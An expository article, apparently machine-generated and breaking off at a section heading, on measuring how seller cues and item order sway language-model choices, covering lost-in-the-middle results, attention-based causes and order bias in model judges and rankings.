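# Position and order effects when measuring how third-party content sways language models

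## Measuring influence when no answer is correct

Language models read product listings, search results and web pages on people's behalf, and increasingly make the choice too. Much of what they read is third-party content, meaning text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Sellers and website owners have an interest in how models respond to this text, and researchers run experiments to measure how much it sways models' choices. But a model's choice also depends on the order in which it receives the items, so a product may win because it came first. An experimenter who overlooks this can mistake the effect of the order for the effect of a seller's words, or miss an effect that the words do have.

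The difficulty is greatest when no choice is wrong. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked several models to recommend one of two products to a customer. One prompt offers two pairs of headphones, the Aeris ANC-700 and the Voltic Studio One. Both cost $129.99, have 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings, and run for up to 30 hours on a charge. The two descriptions give the same facts in slightly different words, but the second ends with an extra sentence: "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The model must answer "Left" or "Right".

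Accuracy cannot measure influence when neither answer is wrong. For tasks that do have a right answer, it can. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and, for some tests, stocked it with products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. The cheaper product was the right choice, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. But the researchers point out that ordinary shopping has no single right product, and they used randomised experiments for the rest of the study.

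### Susceptibility

Even when no answer is correct, a researcher can compare what a model does with and without a piece of text. Researchers usually define a causal effect this way. The standard textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) compares the outcome when someone takes an action with the outcome when they withhold it. Its first example is a patient who dies after a heart transplant but would have lived without one. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers compare averages across groups. With language models, the action is adding text to the input, and researchers average over repeated trials.

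Some vocabulary makes this exact. The *cue* is the piece of third-party content whose influence the experiment measures, here the best-seller sentence. The *target* is the item that carries the cue. An item's *choice share* is the fraction of trials in which the model chooses it. *Susceptibility* is then a difference:

susceptibility = target's choice share with the cue − target's choice share without it

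with everything else the same on both sides. The definition also covers experiments that rewrite a whole description, in which case the target is the product with the new text. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description and ran 200 trials before and 200 after. The rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping, and by 5.6 points with GPT-4.1.

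Other cues have much larger effects. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop in a simulated grocery store with two products in each category. The models chose the target product about 50% of the time without a cue. When a label said the target had the highest customer satisfaction in its category, they chose it 96% to 98% of the time, a susceptibility of 46 to 48 points. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three decision models, a newer kind of system that picks among options without generating text. The effect was smallest for Microsoft's Decision-1, whose rate of choosing the target rose from 49% to 75%.

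These numbers depend a good deal on the options being compared, as well as on the model and the cue. Two headphones with the same price, rating and specifications make a *near-tie*, a choice between options so similar in quality that small influences can decide it. Buecheler and colleagues also tried the sentence "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing," which is hardly a reason to buy headphones. At equal price, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the product with the serial number in 99% of trials, while Llama-3.3-70B chose it in 50%. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on pairs of products from a web store. Cues moved GPT-5's choices by 13 points on average when the products differed in price and rating, and by 53 points when both were equal. A susceptibility of 50 points in a near-tie therefore does not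 mean that the cue would lead the model to choose a worse product, which is one reason Buecheler and colleagues then measured how large a price premium each cue can offset.

### Following a cue need not be an error

A best-seller sentence, if true, is evidence, so a model that is susceptible to it is not necessarily gullible. Ten thousand buyers may know something about the headphones that the specifications leave out, and a person with no other way to choose between two products might sensibly follow them. Halimeh and colleagues use the psychologists' term "informational influence" for the way people treat the choices of others as a sign of what to do, above all when they are uncertain. They also distinguish such labels, including the satisfaction labels that are ordinary in shops, from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in the content that a model processes.

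When a cue carries information, the difference in choice shares combines the effects of the information and its presentation, as Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge. To isolate presentation, they ended one product's description with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." GPT-4o chose the product with the "keep" wording in 72% of trials, a preference that is difficult to defend because both sentences report the same return rate. Llama-3.3-70B split its choices evenly.

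Other responses look more discerning. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, chose headphones with the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" in every trial at equal price, but never chose a coffee machine with the same sentence in 144 trials. Responses also depend on what the user wants. When Cherep and colleagues told models that the user distrusts expert recommendations, the effect of expert endorsements nearly vanished. When the models were told that the user values such recommendations highly, they almost always followed them. A user of the second kind would presumably be annoyed by a model that ignored them. So whether a response to a cue is a fault depends on whether the cue is true and relevant and on what the user cares about. A difference in choice shares shows only how far the text moved the choice, not whether the response was a fault.

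### A model that ignores the cue

Even this modest reading fails if something other than the cue changed the choice. An item's *slot* is its place in the order in which the model receives the items. A *position effect* is a change in the model's output caused by an item's slot rather than its content. The most familiar kind is a *first-item preference*, a tendency to choose or rank highly whatever comes first. In trials by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first product 56% of the time overall and about 65% of the time when the cue gave it little basis for choosing.

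Suppose a model picks the first of two equal products in 65% of trials and ignores the best-seller sentence, so its true susceptibility is zero. A researcher runs trials without the cue, shuffling the products, and finds that the target wins half of them, as it should. The target's win rate in trials with the cue will depend on its position in those trials.

| Target's slot in trials with the cue | Share with the cue | Share without the cue | Apparent susceptibility |
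|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 65% | 50% | +15 points |
| Always second | 35% | 50% | −15 points |
| First in half, second in half | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The same indifferent model appears easily swayed, averse to best-sellers, or unmoved, depending on the order. Only the last row correctly shows it as unmoved, because that row uses a *balanced order*, a set of orders in which the target fills each slot equally often.

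A little algebra covers every arrangement in between. If the target stands first in a fraction f of the trials, the model chooses it with probability 0.65f + 0.35(1 − f), which simplifies to 0.35 + 0.30f. Write f₁ for that fraction in the trials with the cue and f₀ for the fraction in the trials without it. The apparent susceptibility is

0.30 × (f₁ − f₀).

In the top row, f₁ is 1 and f₀ is one half, so the error is 15 points. The worst case is a target that is always first with the cue and always second without it, which makes a sentence with no influence appear to have 30 points of it. If the target is first in every trial, with or without the cue, both shares are 65% and the error disappears.

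### Three problems that share a name

Complaints about a "position confound" can refer to any of three problems. Hernán and Robins give each its own chapter, and the remedies differ.

*Confounding*, in these experiments, means that the slot varies with the cue, so that f₁ and f₀ differ. The first two rows of the table are examples. It also arises easily outside the laboratory, as when a store labels its best-sellers and puts them at the top of the page. Running more trials does not correct the error. Ten thousand runs of the top row would give a very precise but still wrong estimate of 15 points.

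*Effect modification* here means that the size of a cue's effect depends on the product's slot. It can occur even when the comparison is fair because the slot is the same with and without the cue. Between two identical products with no cue, Jev always picked the first. In the headphone trials of Buecheler and colleagues, which used balanced orders, adding the words "A popular choice." to one product, the target, brought its share to 68%. If Jev treats closely matched headphones without a cue as it treats identical ones, the target's share in the first slot was already 100% without the cue, so the cue could not raise it. All of the gain must then have come from the second slot, where the share rose from zero to at least 36%. An experiment that always put the target first would have measured no susceptibility, while one that always put it second would have measured at least 36 points, and each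 result would have been correct for its slot.

Effect modification is thus a property of the model, and averaging it away loses information. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, recommends reporting an effect at every level of the variable that modifies it, because an overall average can mask the differences. Here, that means reporting a separate figure for each slot.

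*Noise* arises when slots vary by chance. If a coin toss decides the order in each trial, the slot does not depend on the cue, but a short run of tosses can be lopsided. The target has about a 13% chance of coming first in 13 or more of 20 trials. If it comes first in 13, the model in the example would be expected to choose it in 54.5% of trials, which looks like a small effect of the cue. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024) write in *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* that random allocation balances other factors "on average", so a single short experiment can still be unbalanced. Unlike confounding, this error shrinks as trials accumulate. With 2,000 trials, chance imbalance in the order would rarely shift the expected share by more than 0.7 percentage points. Researchers can also remove this part of the noise directly. Allouah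 and colleagues used the same shuffles before and after they changed a description, so any imbalance in the order was the same in both conditions.

### Log-odds

Percentage points are easy to read but awkward to add. A cue that lifts a product from 50% to 75% cannot also lift one from 90% to 115%. Analysts therefore often work with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

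log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the 65% of the example has log-odds of about 0.62. The *logistic function* goes the other way and turns log-odds x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Log-odds of 1.1 correspond to a probability of 75%. Kaltenpoth and colleagues estimated roughly this probability for Decision-1, where the satisfaction label added about 1.1 to log-odds that started close to zero.

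Analysts commonly assume that influences add on the log-odds scale, so that a cue contributes the same amount in every slot. This assumption can fail. The scale also causes problems at the extremes, because a share of 100% has infinite log-odds. In the study by Halimeh and colleagues, two Claude models chose the target every time in some conditions, and the estimates for those conditions depended partly on the researchers' statistical assumptions.

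Whether the slot changes a cue's effect can also depend on the scale. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification*, a paper on epidemiological method, makes the general point that the presence, direction and size of effect modification can all depend on the measure. Suppose the model from the example is given a cue that does work and adds 1.1 log-odds in either slot. In the first slot the target goes from 65% to 85%, a gain of 20 points. In the second it goes from 35% to 62%, a gain of 27. The cue's effect therefore differs between slots by seven percentage points, but is the same on the log-odds scale.

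## Position effects on tasks with a right answer

Position effects are easiest to see when a question has one correct answer. A researcher can move that answer from slot to slot, keep everything else the same, and attribute any change in accuracy to the slot. Much of what researchers know about position effects comes from such tests, which use questions about facts rather than products.

### Lost in the middle

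Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, ran the best-known test. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that annotators had matched with an answer in Wikipedia. A model received a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages. One passage contained the answer. The others were *distractors*, which a search system had ranked as highly relevant but which did not answer the question. The researchers moved the answer passage through the list and checked how often the model's reply contained a correct answer. With 20 passages, they found these accuracies:

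| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when the passage with the answer moved from first to tenth of 20. With no passages, it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly, slightly more than it did with 20 passages and the answer in the middle. With only the passage containing the answer, it got 88.3% right. Its accuracy by position forms a lopsided U, high at the start, low in the middle and somewhat higher at the end. The other models fit this pattern loosely. LongChat-13B gained little when the answer was in the last passage, and Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only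 about four points across positions.

The distractors in this experiment ran from most to least relevant, as search results do, so the models may have used position as a clue to relevance. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came later, but the curve stayed U-shaped.

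They also tried a task with almost no meaning to interpret, in which the model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect in every slot, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer input limit fell to 45.6% in its worst slot. When the researchers named the identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model scored 100%, presumably because the target was already in its input when it processed the list. Repeating the question barely improved results on the Wikipedia task.

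Later work suggests that the U-shaped pattern may not be general. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 59 models, used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments), about the length of a novel. The 20 passages in the earlier test came to around 3,000 tokens. *HELMET* placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths. Most models did best when the answer was near the end of the input, and some did best when it was near the start. In long inputs, models often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

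The task may matter too. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports an experiment that moved a rule among five places in a file of standing instructions for coding agents. It found no detectable U-shaped position effect, though the data could not rule out a small one. One explanation it suggests is that the effect is strongest when a question points to a single passage, and no question points to a standing rule. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that the middle is always the weak position, and have to measure the position effect for the model, length and task they are using.

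### Causes inside the model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, every token updates its internal representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens. This step is called *attention*, and the weights add up to one. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the *causal mask*. The mask gives early text an advantage that grows with each layer.

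A text of three tokens is enough to see why. Suppose that every token spreads its attention equally over the tokens it can reach. In the first layer, the third token takes a third of its information from each of the three, and the second token takes half from the first and half from itself. In the second layer, the third token again averages all three, but the second token is now already half made up of the first. The third token's total dependence on the first is therefore

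(1/3) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18, or about 61%.

It depends on the second token for 28% and on itself for only 11%. After a third layer, the first token's share reaches 79%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this result. In a network that consists only of attention with a causal mask, every token's dependence on the first token approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text says. After t layers, its dependence on the token in place j, for any j after the first, is at most

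C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks faster for later tokens. Letting tokens attend only to a window of recent ones slows the process but does not stop it, because information still travels from window to window.

Real models do not collapse onto their first token, partly because each layer adds its result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so some of the token's own content survives. When Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included this feature in their analysis in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, the collapse was no longer inevitable.

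*Position encodings* tend to favour recent text instead. They represent each token's position, many of them through the distance between tokens. One simple kind subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score for each token of distance. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so with a penalty of 0.01 per token, text 100 tokens back gets e^(−1), or 37%, of the weight it would get at zero distance. Rotary encoding, which most of the models in HELMET use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that it also weakens attention with distance within a layer. The mask therefore favours early text and the encoding favours late text, while text in the middle gets neither advantage in full. Herasimchyk and colleagues find that the combined effects often produce a U-shaped curve.

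Researchers have not settled how much of this is due to the encoding. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured the influence of each position in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks and found a U before any training, identical with and without rotary encoding. Standard training did not remove it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, put more emphasis on the training task. They found that tasks requiring long-term retrieval produced a preference for the start, tasks requiring mostly recent information produced a preference for the end, and training on both produced a U. The two accounts are compatible, since a network could begin with a U that training then strengthens or weakens.

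In trained models, some attention goes to the start and end whatever is there. The first few tokens often become *attention sinks*, which draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, measured how much attention Vicuna, a model with seven billion parameters, paid to each of 20 passages. The first and last passages received the most, and this remained true after the researchers shuffled the passages. They then approximated the attention to a passage as a sum:

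attention = relevance of the passage + bias of the slot + noise.

To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each slot and recorded the attention it received. Subtracting that figure from the attention a real passage receives in the same slot estimates the passage's relevance. Comparing a product with and without a cue in the same slot follows the same logic.

When the answer passage was in the middle of 20, it ranked among the top three 21% of the time by raw attention and 68% of the time by corrected attention. Vicuna's attention evidently did reflect the passage's relevance, but position bias had masked it. When the researchers corrected the attention while the model was answering, accuracy for passages in the middle rose by 6 to 15 points across two models and two sets of questions. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports a similar intervention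 on three Qwen3 models. Strengthening attention to the middle passages inverted the U-shaped curve, and a well-chosen setting flattened it. Such interventions provide better evidence than correlations do that attention helps cause the position effect. They do not explain where the bias came from, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether the training data, the architecture or the optimisation is responsible.

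### Newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on eight models. These range in size from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion), and also include OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first task was MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They asked each question four times, moving the correct answer from option A to B, C and D. For each model they report the *spread*, which is its accuracy with the correct answer in the best position minus its accuracy with the correct answer in the worst.

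They also varied the prompt. The model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and it either did or did not see five worked examples. The spreads, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Direct | Direct, 5 examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
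| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less prone to position effects. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but the trend among the others is weak. Averaged over the four prompts, the spread is 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 6.6 for Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. The prompt matters at least as much as model size, so a spread describes a model together with a prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut DeepSeek-V4's spread from 8.1 points to 1.5. Adding worked examples to a direct prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's spread from 1.6 to 10.1, possibly because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed.

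Experiments on third-party content often require a one-word answer such as "Left" or "Right". Unless the model reasons before it answers, this format may produce larger position effects than the model would show in ordinary use.

Some spreads were much larger in languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's spread rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 points in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B's was 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4's stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. A model that passes a position test in English may therefore fail it in another language.

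The second task was close to the original lost-in-the-middle experiment. The model received 20 documents, with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. In English the spread was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 for the other models, compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo three years earlier. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues drew distractors at random instead of choosing passages that resembled an answer. Arabic was again harder for some models, with spreads of more than 6 points for both DeepSeek models.

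Spreads this small are hard to interpret because the maximum minus the minimum is almost always above zero, even when slots make no difference. With 500 questions per language, if random variation alone changed whether the answer was right on one question in ten between any two slots, the expected spread over five slots would be about 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's spread of 2.1 points in English could therefore be entirely noise. However, Li and colleagues still find U-shaped curves for most models, which noise would not be expected to produce repeatedly. In the multiple-choice task, the first option generally did best. Finding a passage and choosing among options apparently involve different position effects, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

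Models that write out long reasoning before answering had even flatter curves. Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without this "thinking" mode and examined 65 questions on which thinking helped. In 38% of them, the ordinary mode failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it failed to pick out the most relevant document. They call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias, though these models use more computation and answer more slowly. That conclusion covers questions with a correct answer.

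### Realistic retrieval

Most of these experiments place one helpful passage among unhelpful ones, but real search results are messier. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and adds the top results to the model's input. Several results may contain the answer, or none may, and some may be misleading. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a passage's position still matters under these conditions.

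They first scored how misleading each irrelevant passage was by giving a model a question and that passage, and telling it to decline if the passage did not contain an answer. The *distracting effect* is the probability that the model answered anyway. With a single relevant passage among four harmless ones, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B varied from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the relevant passage's position, with the usual dip in the middle. A strongly misleading passage also had a larger distracting effect at the start or end of the input (36% to 44%) than in between (28% to 34%).

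Cuconasu and colleagues then used real search results and arranged the top five in several orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the slots that the model used best. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was 71.7% with that order and 71.0% with a random one. No arrangement gave significantly different accuracy from random shuffling, for this model or for three Llama models. They suggest that this is because good search systems rank both relevant and misleading passages highly, and a favourable slot strengthens the effect of both. More than 60% of questions had at least one strongly misleading passage among the top ten results.

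This is good reason not to worry much about order if the goal is accurate answers on average. It is less reassuring if the goal is to measure how far one particular text sways a model, because an average can stay the same while many individual answers change in opposite directions. Position also changed the influence of the misleading passage, which is the closest thing in these experiments to a cue because it is third-party text that can pull the model towards an answer. With the relevant passage first, moving the misleading one from the middle to the end reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

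In the extreme case, a model does not use the text at all, so the text cannot sway it. Suppose a best-seller sentence in the middle of forty long listings has no effect. The model may have considered the sentence without being swayed, or it may have made as little use of it as GPT-3.5-Turbo made of the tenth passage. An agent that browses a shop may not even have opened the listing. The first explanation is the only one under which low susceptibility suggests that the model would resist the same sentence elsewhere. Researchers can check by giving the model the same input and asking which product claims to be a best-seller. A wrong answer would suggest that the sentence could not have affected the model's choice. A right answer is weaker evidence that the model used the sentence when choosing, because the question itself directs the model to it.

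### Equal accuracy and unequal preferences

It is tempting to read the small spreads of newer models as proof that order no longer affects their choices. But tests with a right answer detect a preference for a slot only when the model does not know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction q of the questions and picks it wherever it stands. On the rest, it guesses, and a fraction g of its guesses go to a given slot. When the correct answer is in that slot, the model's accuracy is

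q + (1 − q) × g.

The spread between the best and worst slots is therefore

(1 − q) × (g in the best slot − g in the worst slot).

A model that knows 98% of the answers and always guesses A on the rest has a spread of only two points. GPT-5.2's spread of 3.6 points with the direct prompt is therefore compatible with a mild preference or a strong one. When guessing, the gap between how often it picks its most and least favoured slots would be 18 points if it knew 80% of the answers, and 72 points if it knew 95%. This formula leaves out partial knowledge, which real models also have, but a small spread can still occur with a strong preference.

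Under the formula, the results of Li and colleagues could also reflect how often models guess. Larger models can answer more questions without guessing, and reasoning helps a model work out answers it would otherwise have to guess. Both would shrink the spread even if the preference behind the guesses stayed the same. In languages where a model can answer fewer questions, more guessing would widen the spread. The published spreads are not enough to distinguish these explanations from a real change in preference.

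When two products are equally good, q is zero and the choices show the model's full preference for a position, as when the decision model Jev always picked the first of two identical products. The same model could still be equally accurate across positions on questions it finds easy. To learn whether order affects a model's choices between nearly equal options, researchers have to test it on such options in both orders.

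## Position effects on judging, ranking and choosing

Researchers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, because human raters are slow and expensive. The model reads a question and two answers and picks the one it judges better. There may be no correct verdict, as when the answers are equally good. Researchers have tested such comparisons in both orders since 2023. An *order flip* is a pair of trials in which the model's choice changes when the same two items swap slots. The content is identical in both trials, so the change must come from either the slot or chance.

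### Early tests of model judges

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three models then compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
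| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had language models compare pairs of answers from different chatbots, scoring each answer from 1 to 10. When ChatGPT judged its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, an open model, swapping the order changed the verdict on 66 of 80 questions. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, 37 of the 80 verdicts changed. The prompts in both studies told the judge not to let the order influence it.

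GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in one of the two studies, while ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, favoured the second in the other. The prompts differed, and later work suggests that a change of prompt can be enough to reverse the favoured slot. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare two summaries of a news article, with the article placed either above or below the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs. When the article came last, it chose the first summary in both orders for 7% of pairs and the second in both orders for 26%. In a product-choice experiment, moving the customer's request from above the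 products to below them might have a similar effect.

Newer judges still often change their verdicts when the order is swapped. In the summary experiment, the rates ranged from 24% to 53% when the judge had to pick a winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 answer pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama3-8B.

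Chance explains only a small part of this. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 15 judges repeat some comparisons three times in the same order. GPT-4's most common verdict accounted for 97% of its answers, yet it preferred the same answer in both orders only about 82% of the time. A judge can also give stable verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts more reliably than any other judge but had one of the largest position biases. A model that always picks the first item gives the same verdict on every repeat, so repeating trials in a single order cannot reveal a position effect.

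### Four explanations for the same choice

Suppose a model picks option A, which comes first in its input. It may favour the first slot or the letter A, or it may find no difference between the options and default to the first. If the task is to rank a list, the model may have returned the items in the order it received them. Further trials can distinguish these explanations, which all fit the result of a single trial.

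| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a slot | Change or remove the labels, keep the order | The model still favours the same slot |
| Preference for a label | Attach the label to a different slot | The preference moves with the label |
| Copying the input order | Shuffle a list and compare input with output | Each output closely matches its input |
| Default for ties | Allow "equal", or make one option slightly better | The preference disappears |

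Label effects are easy to overlook because each label usually stays in the same position. In an example from *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions. It may have favoured the letter D or the last option, and testing a single order could not show which. The researchers then moved the answer texts between the lettered slots and took a majority vote, which reduces the effect of either preference but does not show which one the system had.

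To separate a preference for position from a preference for name, Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants whose answers the judges compared. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs with the original names. With the new names, it favoured the first in 11% and the second in 29%, so most of its apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30% of pairs with the original names and 29% with the new ones, which suggests that it preferred the position itself.

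Studies of multiple-choice questions disagree about whether models more strongly prefer certain option letters or certain positions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that removing the letters greatly reduced models' bias while shuffling them barely changed it, and concludes that letters are a main cause. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes the shuffling test because its results varied widely between models. When the 2024 study replaced the letters with rare symbols, models still favoured particular symbols, but the bias changed unpredictably. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ignore both labels and order, then changed each separately (*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*). On one set of comparisons, the model's choices were consistent 79.0% of the time when only the labels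 changed and 45.5% when only the order did. Researchers therefore need to test for both preferences in the model they are studying.

In an experiment on third-party content, swapping the order of the products balances both slot and label when the labels stay with the slots, so that the first product is always "Left", for example. If a product instead keeps the name "Option A" wherever it appears, swapping does not balance out any preference for that name.

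A default for ties can look exactly like a slot preference. The default decides the choice only when the model notices no difference between the options, while a slot preference can outweigh a small difference that the model has noticed. The judges in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues could declare ties and always did so for identical answers, whereas Jev had to choose and always took the first.

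Zarei and colleagues tested the same idea on different but closely matched summaries by letting judges answer "Equal". Judges then picked the same slot in both orders less often in seven of the eight combinations. But many said "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's rate of picking the same slot twice fell from 27% to 13%, but it answered "Equal" in exactly one order for 26% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 used "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%, so offering the option changed its choices even though it almost never used it.

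The "Equal" option worked better when judges assessed one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of each summary first. Across both orders, they picked the same slot in only 2% to 10% of comparisons and answered "Equal" both times in 51% to 67%. This supports the researchers' view that judges fall back on position when they cannot tell which summary is better. It does not prove that view, because writing the analysis may also have helped the judges see differences.

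### Copied rankings and Kendall's tau

When a model ranks a whole list, two rankings can agree about some items and disagree about others, so counting flips is not enough. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a user's favourite films or books and asked it to rank 10, 20 or 30 candidates. They repeatedly shuffled the candidates, reversed each shuffled list, and compared the resulting rankings with a statistic called *Kendall's tau*.

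To calculate it, take every possible pair of items and check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose one ranking is Alien, Brazil, Casablanca, Dune and the other is Brazil, Alien, Casablanca, Dune. Five of the six pairs of films are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, exact opposites have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2.

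After a reversal of the input, Bito and colleagues found these average values:

| Candidates | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Reversing the list changed the relative order of about one pair in six with ten films, and more than one in four with thirty. Some of this could be chance, since the model's output varies between runs. A side experiment in the study, which used unshuffled lists of ten films alternating between popular and unpopular titles, gives a rough idea of how much. Repeated runs on the same list had a tau of 0.90, meaning that about 5% of pairs changed order by chance. After a reversal, tau was 0.63, meaning that about 18% changed.

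The model did not copy the order of its input list. Tau between the input list and the output ranking averaged 0.22 for ten films and 0.27 for ten books, and was lower for longer lists, whereas copying would give 1. If the researchers averaged the absolute values of tau, even unrelated lists of ten would average about 0.20.

A low value on this test does not rule out other position effects. A model that moved both the first and last items up would produce a ranking that looked almost unrelated to the input order. Reversing the list could also miss this preference, because each item would move to an equally favoured slot. Random shuffles would detect it. In this study, shuffles gave similar results to reversals, with a tau of 0.71 for ten films and 0.51 for thirty.

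Asking the model to pick one item at a time, and removing each pick from the list, made rankings more stable. With thirty books, tau after a reversal rose from 0.47 to 0.65. But the ranking became less accurate, as the share of the user's three top-rated books that appeared in the model's top five fell from 53% to 44%.

### The quality gap

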